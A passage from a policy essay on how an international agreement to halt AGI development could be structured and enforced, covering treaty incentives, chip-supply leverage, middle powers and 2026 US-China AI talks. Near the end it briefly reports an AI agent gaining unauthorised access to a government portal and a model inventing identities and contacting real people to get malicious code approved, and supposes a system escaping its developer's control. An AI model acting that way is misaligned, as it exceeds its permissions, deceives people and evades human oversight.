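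A halt would shrink this premium. Members could not train better models than they already had, while outsiders could catch up or copy those models. Access to members' models would become a weaker reason to join every year. Computing power would keep its value for longer, since outsiders would still need chips to run whatever models they had.

A state also needs a reason to stay in an agreement after it has received the first benefits. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes the incentives to ratify a treaty, stay in it and comply with it, and proposes a fund that repays members as they cut emissions. In an AI agreement, each member could pay a deposit and get part of it back each year that inspectors confirmed its compliance. A state that left would lose the rest. Richer members could pay poorer members' deposits, though the poorer states would then have less of their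 own money at stake.

### Delaying entry into force

Early members take a risk, because they accept limits before they know who else will. A treaty can reduce that risk by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it.

Suppose that in the five-state example each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.4. Two members can impose a loss of only 0.8, so a third state still prefers to stay outside. Three members can impose 1.2, which is enough to bring in the fourth and then the fifth. If the treaty takes effect only after three ratifications, a state that is deciding whether to ratify faces these payoffs:

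| How many others have ratified | If it ratifies | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 11 | 10.4 |

Ratifying is never worse for a state than not ratifying, so no state has a reason to wait for others to ratify first. But the clause requires states that have ratified to wait for the rest before going ahead. If only two states ratified, each could gain 2 by going ahead without the third, and the third would then stay outside.

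The choice of ratification threshold can determine whether a treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. No single small state could block it, and it took effect in 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. It is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

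An AGI agreement could take effect only once the United States and China have both ratified it, since neither would accept limits without the other, along with other members that together account for a set share of the world's chip production. Using a share of production would avoid naming Taiwan, whose factories the agreement needs but which China does not accept as a state. Taiwan could join under a special status, as it did in the World Trade Organization, where it is a "separate customs territory". Because computing power will keep growing before the agreement takes effect, signatories should start registering new chips when they sign.

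### Where chip supply gives leverage

If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, they would control nearly every step in making advanced chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks it would then be virtually impossible for an outsider to produce competitive AI hardware. Chips that outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete. This would give the coalition strong leverage over any country that wants advanced AI and cannot make its own chips, which describes almost every country.

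The same leverage is much weaker if China stays outside. China is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, and the more chips it makes, the more it can sell to other countries that refuse to join. ORF Middle East, a think tank, sees one Chinese achievement, which is not yet commercially viable, as a sign that sustained pressure may speed up a country's own innovation. Export controls that hold China back today may therefore shorten the time they remain effective. If China joined, its growing production would be much less of a problem, because inspectors could register chips at Chinese factories as they would at Taiwanese ones.

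Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also weaken the leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* contrasts a future in which a few laboratories pull far ahead with one in which open models remain good enough for most purposes. In the second, a state can refuse to join and still have useful AI. Members can stop publishing new models, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded. An outsider would still need many chips to train a more advanced model, so the chip controls would continue to limit dangerous development even after they no longer gave states much reason to join.

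### Starting with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would begin with the two superpowers. They think a coalition that included both could attract nearly all other states, because most countries depend on one or the other for trade, security or technology. Reluctant governments could be offered benefits first and face sanctions if those failed. The founders would also pay for most of the early monitoring, which would make joining cheaper for smaller countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* argues that the superpowers could cooperate despite their distrust, because enemies have joined forces before when something threatened them both.

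This route would work quickly once the United States and China had agreed, because a third country could no longer play them off against each other or buy from one what the other refused to sell. But it gives everyone else nothing to do until the two agree, which may never happen.

### Starting with the middle powers

Other proposals would start with middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Canada, Japan and Brazil would fit this definition.

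Supporters of this route argue that these countries cannot win a race to superintelligence and would suffer from a catastrophe as much as the country that caused it. Even if the race ended safely, they would have to hope that the winner respected their independence. These countries therefore have good reason to want nobody to build superintelligence. Some of them also supply things the superpowers need.

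The most ambitious plan is for middle powers to form a binding coalition against superintelligence without waiting for either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse to buy AI services from them. If an outsider went ahead with dangerous research, penalties would escalate from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so that the target could not punish one of them for moving first. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

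The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. The rich allies of the United States could easily reach the GDP threshold alone, but they have only about a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries. The plan's supporters hope that as the coalition grew, each superpower would see an advantage in joining and leaving its rival isolated.

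Some governments have taken much smaller steps. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre responded for the Future of Life Institute that countries should also shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Countries could do this under their own laws, without an international agreement.

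### Whether middle powers have enough leverage

The Netherlands, home of the lithography monopolist ASML, is a good test. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 talks, in which the United States wanted the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling certain older machines to China. The Dutch government gained some time and let ASML ship many machines in 2023, but it imposed the controls largely because of American pressure. None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had made them hold back.

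ASML depends heavily on the United States. Its most advanced machines use light sources built in San Diego, and it makes the machines under an American licence. If the Dutch had cut off the United States, Washington could have cut off ASML's parts. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace what it supplies, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and can't escalate to force it to give in. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

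A group of suppliers would be stronger than the Netherlands alone. Governments that believed their countries' survival was at stake would also accept larger losses than the Dutch did over export sales. But the United States could threaten each member's trade or military protection separately and offer rewards to those that left. Supporters of the coalition suggest heavy penalties for leaving, and admit that governments could hold out only if they were deeply convinced of the danger.

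The United States is already offering rewards of this kind. In October 2026, it joined 16 other countries in endorsing a plan to use AI in science and widen researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The countries include Germany, Japan and South Korea, which a coalition of suppliers would want as members. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

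Some advisers think middle powers should cooperate with a superpower instead of confronting it. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, so they should help it and ask for guarantees in return. Chatham House describes a similar option in which a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access. This may be the safest choice for a single country, but it intensifies the race. If most middle powers choose it, both superpowers gain partners and neither has a reason to stop. The middle powers then face their own free-rider problem, since each would like the others to risk confronting Washington.

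Middle powers are therefore unlikely to force the United States or China to halt, at least while both expect to gain a great deal from AGI. They could do more by preparing for an agreement between the two. They can pass laws on chip registration, train inspectors and decide together which benefits they would want in return for joining. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise such cooperation. If the superpowers did agree, these countries could join within weeks and act as the outside enforcer that two racing superpowers lack.

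### Whether an agreement would freeze the present order

Some governments may object that the states already ahead in AI would write the rules and keep their advantages. Critics have long said this of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep such weapons and forbids them to all other members. Indian politicians have called this "nuclear apartheid", and India has never joined. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than fifty years later they still have thousands of warheads. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no state that has them has joined it.

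The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants its agreement to have at least as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its draft could be criticized, as that treaty has been, for favoring countries that are already ahead. The United States and China would keep most of the world's chips and the best existing models, and they would be the first members of the council that decides when the limits end. A country that hoped to build its own AI industry would have to stop when it had barely begun.

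Supporters can reply that the limits on training would also bind the United States and China, whereas the nuclear treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep building weapons. The leaders would give up the most, and an open race would probably leave other countries even further behind. The nuclear treaty also benefits its ordinary members, because their neighbours have promised not to build nuclear weapons either. About 190 states have judged membership worthwhile despite the inequality.

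These replies are good reasons for a halt, but they do not justify giving two countries full control of it. The nuclear treaty promises its members help with civilian nuclear energy, and many members have complained that they received too little. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving each member a legal right to a fixed share of monitored computing power. The United States was able to cut off foreign users in June 2026, and the agreement should prevent both it and China from withdrawing a member's share over an unrelated dispute.

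Other members could also elect representatives to the council. Giving them a vote on every question would slow the response to a breakout, so they might vote only on how to share benefits and when to relax the limits, while a smaller group handles emergencies. The superpowers would lose some control but get more help, since a government that thinks an agreement is unjust may sign under pressure and then make little effort to find the chips hidden on its territory.

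## What would bring the United States and China to agree

No AGI agreement can end a race unless the United States and China both sign it, and neither can force the other to. They are likely to hold back together only if four conditions are met:

- Both leaderships think a race would be worse for them than joint restraint.
- Neither expects a decisive victory that is also safe.
- Each can see whether the other is complying.
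- Each can make its own companies comply.

A well-designed agreement can partly overcome three obstacles. Heavier penalties can deter a government that hopes to win the race, inspections can show each side more of what the other is doing, and new laws can bind companies. But a government that prefers a race to joint restraint has little reason to sign any agreement.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

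Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should talk about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The previous official talks on AI were in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks.

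The new talks began in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both texts:

| | White House | Chinese government |
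|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

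The Chinese text keeps the ordinary name, although the White House said both sides had agreed on the new one. Neither text limits development, provides for inspections or penalizes a government that fails to report an incident. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text does not define an incident either.

A near miss may have hurried the negotiators. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts that in spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to intercept it when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN broke the story on 18 September, and the two sides met in New York two days later. Neither government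 has linked the two events.

A direct line could stop a mistake like this from turning into a battle. Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Like that line, it needs no penalties, because both governments want it to work. It would be of little use against a cheating government, which would not report itself.

The two sides still have to settle who decides that an incident is serious enough to report. According to Huxiu, China wants to avoid a threshold that Washington sets alone. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, proposes that the two governments use the November session to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what to do about a side that does not report them. An agreed response to a failure to report would be a first, small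 form of enforcement.

American officials described a narrower agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the plan included no commitment to slow down. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to a review of the official statements in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

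The two governments have announced very little progress from November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no new commitment on AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next session of the dialogue was planned for that month. Neither government appears to have announced any results from it.

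Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but says it starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would still be an agreement about safety measures, the kind that is easiest to enforce but does least to slow a race.

The choice of officials may also limit the dialogue. In earlier AI talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and focused on security, while China treated the talks more as a way to stabilise relations (*Geopolitechs' China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The 2026 dialogue grew out of trade talks that Bessent leads for the United States. Trade officials can offer concessions that arms control officials can't, such as lower tariffs, but they may also be tempted to give up a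 safety measure for larger farm sales.

### Whether the leaders fear a race

In September 2026 both leaderships dismissed the idea of slowing down, each on the grounds that it would help the other country. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to protect the American lead. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

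Their tone has softened since then. Xi now speaks regularly of human control, and Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind. But on 19 November, the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already set a limit on the talks with China in September, when he wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

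These statements fit governments that worry about accidents and misuse but don't see the race itself as the danger. The one precedent for a shared limit on AI is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it wanted or promised inspections.

In the Chinese commentary *中美AI合作有何新空间*, Zhang (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect the two countries to stop competing over chips, frontier models and military technology. He proposes managing the competition through strict controls on the most sensitive technologies and cooperation on a list of safer subjects, such as incident reporting, testing standards and climate research. The list does not include limits on how capable a model may become.

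Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. A president might hide a desire for an agreement to get better terms, or speak warmly about safety while opposing any agreement. As of December 2026, anyone designing an agreement that depends on both leaders preferring restraint has no good evidence that either does.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

American advocates of racing usually assume that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach AGI first, and that American talk of a race could help create one. If he is right, the United States may be treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma.

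China's published policies mostly support him. The State Council's (2025) "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and it emphasizes open-source models. Its goal is for new smart devices and AI agents to be in use across most of the economy by 2027. If the Chinese government expected a single system to decide the contest, it would have less reason to care how many factories used today's models, and it would probably not encourage its companies to give their best models away.

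China's diplomatic proposals focus on cooperation and on giving other countries more access to AI. Its 2025 action plan on global AI governance, translated by Sinocism (2025), describes AI as a possible "international public good" and calls for safe and controllable development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A further plan in July 2026 called for wider access to data, computing services and open-source AI, along with cooperation on security, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. None of these proposals includes a cap on training, a halt, or penalties for developers that exceed limits.

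The evidence on the other side comes mainly from companies. Alibaba has its roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI. Chinese models have also come very close to American ones. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a public leaderboard. With a lead that size, users comparing the two models' answers would prefer the American one about 55 percent of the time.

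A company can pursue AGI without its government deciding to race, and a country can catch up by copying the leader without planning to overtake it. The narrow gap therefore fits both views. The lack of a public state project also proves little, since a government planning a decisive breakout would hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's position still seems the better reading of the public record. Beijing competes hard in AI, but its documents suggest that it expects AI to be a very useful technology, not a decisive weapon. A government with that expectation gains less by cheating on an agreement, but it also sees less need for restraint. It could change its mind quickly if it came to believe that the United States was about to build something decisive. In Zhang's account, when one side fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage, it invests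 more, and the other responds in kind.

### Whether either side expects to win

With American and Chinese AI systems this close, neither country can count on a large lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubts about winning make a pause more attractive. But a narrow gap also makes cheating more tempting, because in Gan's model the country that cheats takes the lead almost immediately. Leaders are most likely to agree if they think the race is close and doubt that a small lead would be enough to win.

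Washington still acts as though it could keep a lead. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. On 16 November, three days before he met Xi, his government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the limits as a new source of tension despite the friendly meeting. A China Daily editorial had complained a few days earlier that the United States promoted cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

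Chip controls can help or hinder an agreement. They slow the country that is behind, which gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. The United States could also offer to relax them, and it has little else that China badly wants. But American negotiators kept the controls out of the September talks, so China had nothing to gain on chips by accepting limits on AI. The offer will also lose value as China builds its own chip supply chain.

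A leader must also believe that winning could be safe. A government that expects to win but fears losing control of its own system has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival does. Neither president has said publicly that his own country's developers might lose control of a superintelligence. Xi's remarks on human control come closest, but they are too general to show what risk he has in mind.

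### Whether each could see the other comply

The two governments have not begun to build the verification that a halt would need. Neither the September texts nor the agenda Bessent described mentions inspections. Comparing tests could still be useful preparation, because two countries that test models in the same way can later interpret each other's results.

The United States and China already accuse each other without any agreed way to settle the facts. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. China rejected the accusation but still attended the talks, which is mildly encouraging because it shows that a dispute need not end the dialogue. Under a treaty with heavy penalties, the same accusation could have led to an embargo or a walkout.

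The cargo ship case shows that intelligence can be wrong. Analysts will increasingly use AI systems to look for treaty violations, and a system that wrongly reported a secret data centre could set off sanctions or worse. An agreement should therefore require people to check the underlying evidence before a government acts.

### Whether each could bind its own companies

China has stronger means of controlling its AI developers than the United States does. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to register their algorithms and pass security assessments. Beijing has also shown that it will act against its most valuable firms. In November 2020, it stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was to begin. But the 2023 rules do not apply to models that developers use only internally, and a breakout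 would most likely start with one of those. Other countries would also find it hard to tell whether Beijing was enforcing a limit or ignoring a breach.

The United States also showed that it could act quickly when it used export controls in June 2026 to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They would not stop an American company from training a stronger model in an American data centre, so a halt would probably need a new law.

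Members of Congress have proposed several. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main feature | What an AGI agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Limits on training |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Limits on models that stay inside a company |
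| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A fixed limit, and an earlier start |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those provisions would start in December 2028, around the time Kokotajlo expects AI to have automated AI research. A fourth bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced development. Of the four, it comes closest to what the MIRI draft requires each party to do domestically. As of early December, none of the bills had become law.

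A domestic law would not bind China, and if the United States stopped on its own, it would have less to offer in return for a Chinese halt. Congress could avoid this by passing limits that take effect only when China adopts equivalent ones. American negotiators would then have something definite to offer, and China would know that the United States could keep its side of the agreement.

### Support for a slowdown and support for a treaty

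Many more Americans support slowing AI than have said they want a binding agreement with China. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither question mentioned a treaty, Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or what the United States should do if China cheated. Some people who want AI to slow down would refuse those terms, and others might accept a slowdown only if it also bound China.

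Company leaders are divided in a similar way. The debate intensified in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then published his call to pace frontier AI development. He argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China, but he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for stricter regulation of frontier development.

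These calls matter because they come from the companies that would have to comply, but they do not amount to support for an enforceable treaty. A chief executive can favour stricter rules for everyone, and expect to do well under them, without accepting that a foreign government should be able to veto a training run. Amodei wants to stay ahead of China while slowing down with it. These aims are compatible, but the Chinese government is likely to ask whether the slowdown is meant to lock in the American lead.

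A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, up to 67 of 100. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, even though the United States had already stopped testing. An AGI agreement would require the United States to give up much more than the test ban would have.

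Presidents have two easier routes. They can make an agreement on their own authority, as Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a successor can drop it just as easily. They can also ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as Nixon did with the 1972 limits on missile launchers. The second route seems the most promising for AI, because Congress could pass the domestic limits in the same law. In China a treaty needs the approval of the legislature's standing committee, which is very unlikely to oppose the party leadership, so an agreement there depends mainly on Xi.

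### What other governments have offered

Other countries have increased their pressure on the United States and China, but nobody has backed it with penalties. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for a framework with independent oversight, but it would bind the two powers only if they agreed to it. The framework could set common definitions and train inspectors, both of which an agreement between the two powers would need.

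Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory that ignored it would suffer some embarrassment. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

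The US government has opposed more ambitious plans. Stan reports that it asked the Group of 20 not to govern AI. Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Under the current government, a bilateral agreement that the American president could present as his own deal therefore seems more likely to succeed than one negotiated at the UN. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

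### From transparency to a halt

Governments that are not ready for a halt could approach it in steps. An appendix to the MIRI draft describes a staged path that begins with transparency and ends with a full halt. Given the verification methods available in 2026, the steps might look like this:

| Stage | What both countries do | What each learns about the other |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Report serious incidents by a deadline, declare large data centres and the biggest training runs | Whether its declarations match what spies and satellites show |
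| Inspection | Admit inspectors to declared sites, register new chips at the factory | Whether it opens its doors when asked |
| Ceiling | Train nothing larger than the biggest existing models | Whether it can restrain its companies |
| Halt | Lower the limits, restrict research, put the agreed penalties into force | Whether it will give up the race |

If an agreement starts with transparency, a country that is cheated loses very little and finds out before it has given up anything important. Better information also reduces how much the two countries must trust each other in later stages.

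Within each stage, neither side should have to expose itself first, which is what the Baruch Plan asked of the Soviet Union. The two could exchange declarations on the same day and open equal numbers of sites at a time.

But good behaviour in the early stages is weak evidence that a country will comply in the last one. A government that planned to break out later could report every incident and admit every inspector for years, since it would give up little by doing so and would make its rival less wary. The countries would also keep racing until the ceiling took effect. If the first three stages each lasted a year from January 2027, the halt would begin in January 2030, more than a year after the date Kokotajlo gives for automated AI research.

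The two governments could shorten this process by preparing the later stages while the early ones are under way. They could draft the ceiling and pass the domestic laws during the first year, then put the limits into force as soon as inspectors were ready. They could also agree on events that would move them to the next stage early, such as the development of a model that does most AI research without human help.

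The September agreement falls short of the first stage. To reach it, the governments would have to define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, and agree to declare data centres and training runs. Either leader could do this without accepting that a race is worse than restraint, so it is a realistic aim for 2027.

### What a serious incident might change

Many supporters of an agreement expect leaders to change their minds only after a frightening event, and there is some precedent for this. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within a year to a direct line between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Five months after the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires members to notify other countries at once of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The convention also lists the information a government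 must provide, which makes it a useful model for the Chinese-American channel.

A shock can also speed up a race. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. He had seen how destructive the weapon was and concluded that he needed one. A disaster caused by AI would likewise show leaders that AI is powerful as well as dangerous.

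A simple calculation shows how the two lessons can push a government in opposite directions. Suppose the government values joint restraint at 3, a safe win at 5, and a catastrophe at 0. If it thinks cheating carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and is sure of winning otherwise, cheating is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it prefers to cheat. If an accident raises its estimate of the risk to 50 percent, cheating is worth only 2.5, and it prefers restraint. But if the same accident also convinces the government that a safe win would be worth 10, cheating is worth 5, which is more than before the accident.

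The lesson leaders drew from the incident would probably depend on its cause. If a system escaped its developer's control and damaged both countries, leaders would have reason to fear their own laboratories. If an AI system crippled an American power grid and the evidence pointed to China, American officials would more likely demand better AI for defence and retaliation. In the first days, they might not know which had happened. Zhang asks how governments would tell whether an attack by an autonomous system was a technical failure, a crime or an act of state. This uncertainty is the best argument for getting the incident channel working soon, since a prompt and honest warning could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

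Smaller incidents have so far not persuaded either government to accept a limit. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Such cases added to the pressure for regulation and may have helped bring about the dialogue, but people may also get used to frequent minor failures. Huxiu cites a Stanford count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent on the year before.

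Alarm after a larger incident might last only a few months. Governments that already had a draft text, a register of chips and trained inspectors could use that time to bring limits into force, while those starting from nothing might still be arguing over definitions when the alarm faded. Even with these preparations, waiting for a disaster is dangerous, because the first one would have to be bad enough to frighten both leaders but small enough to recover from.
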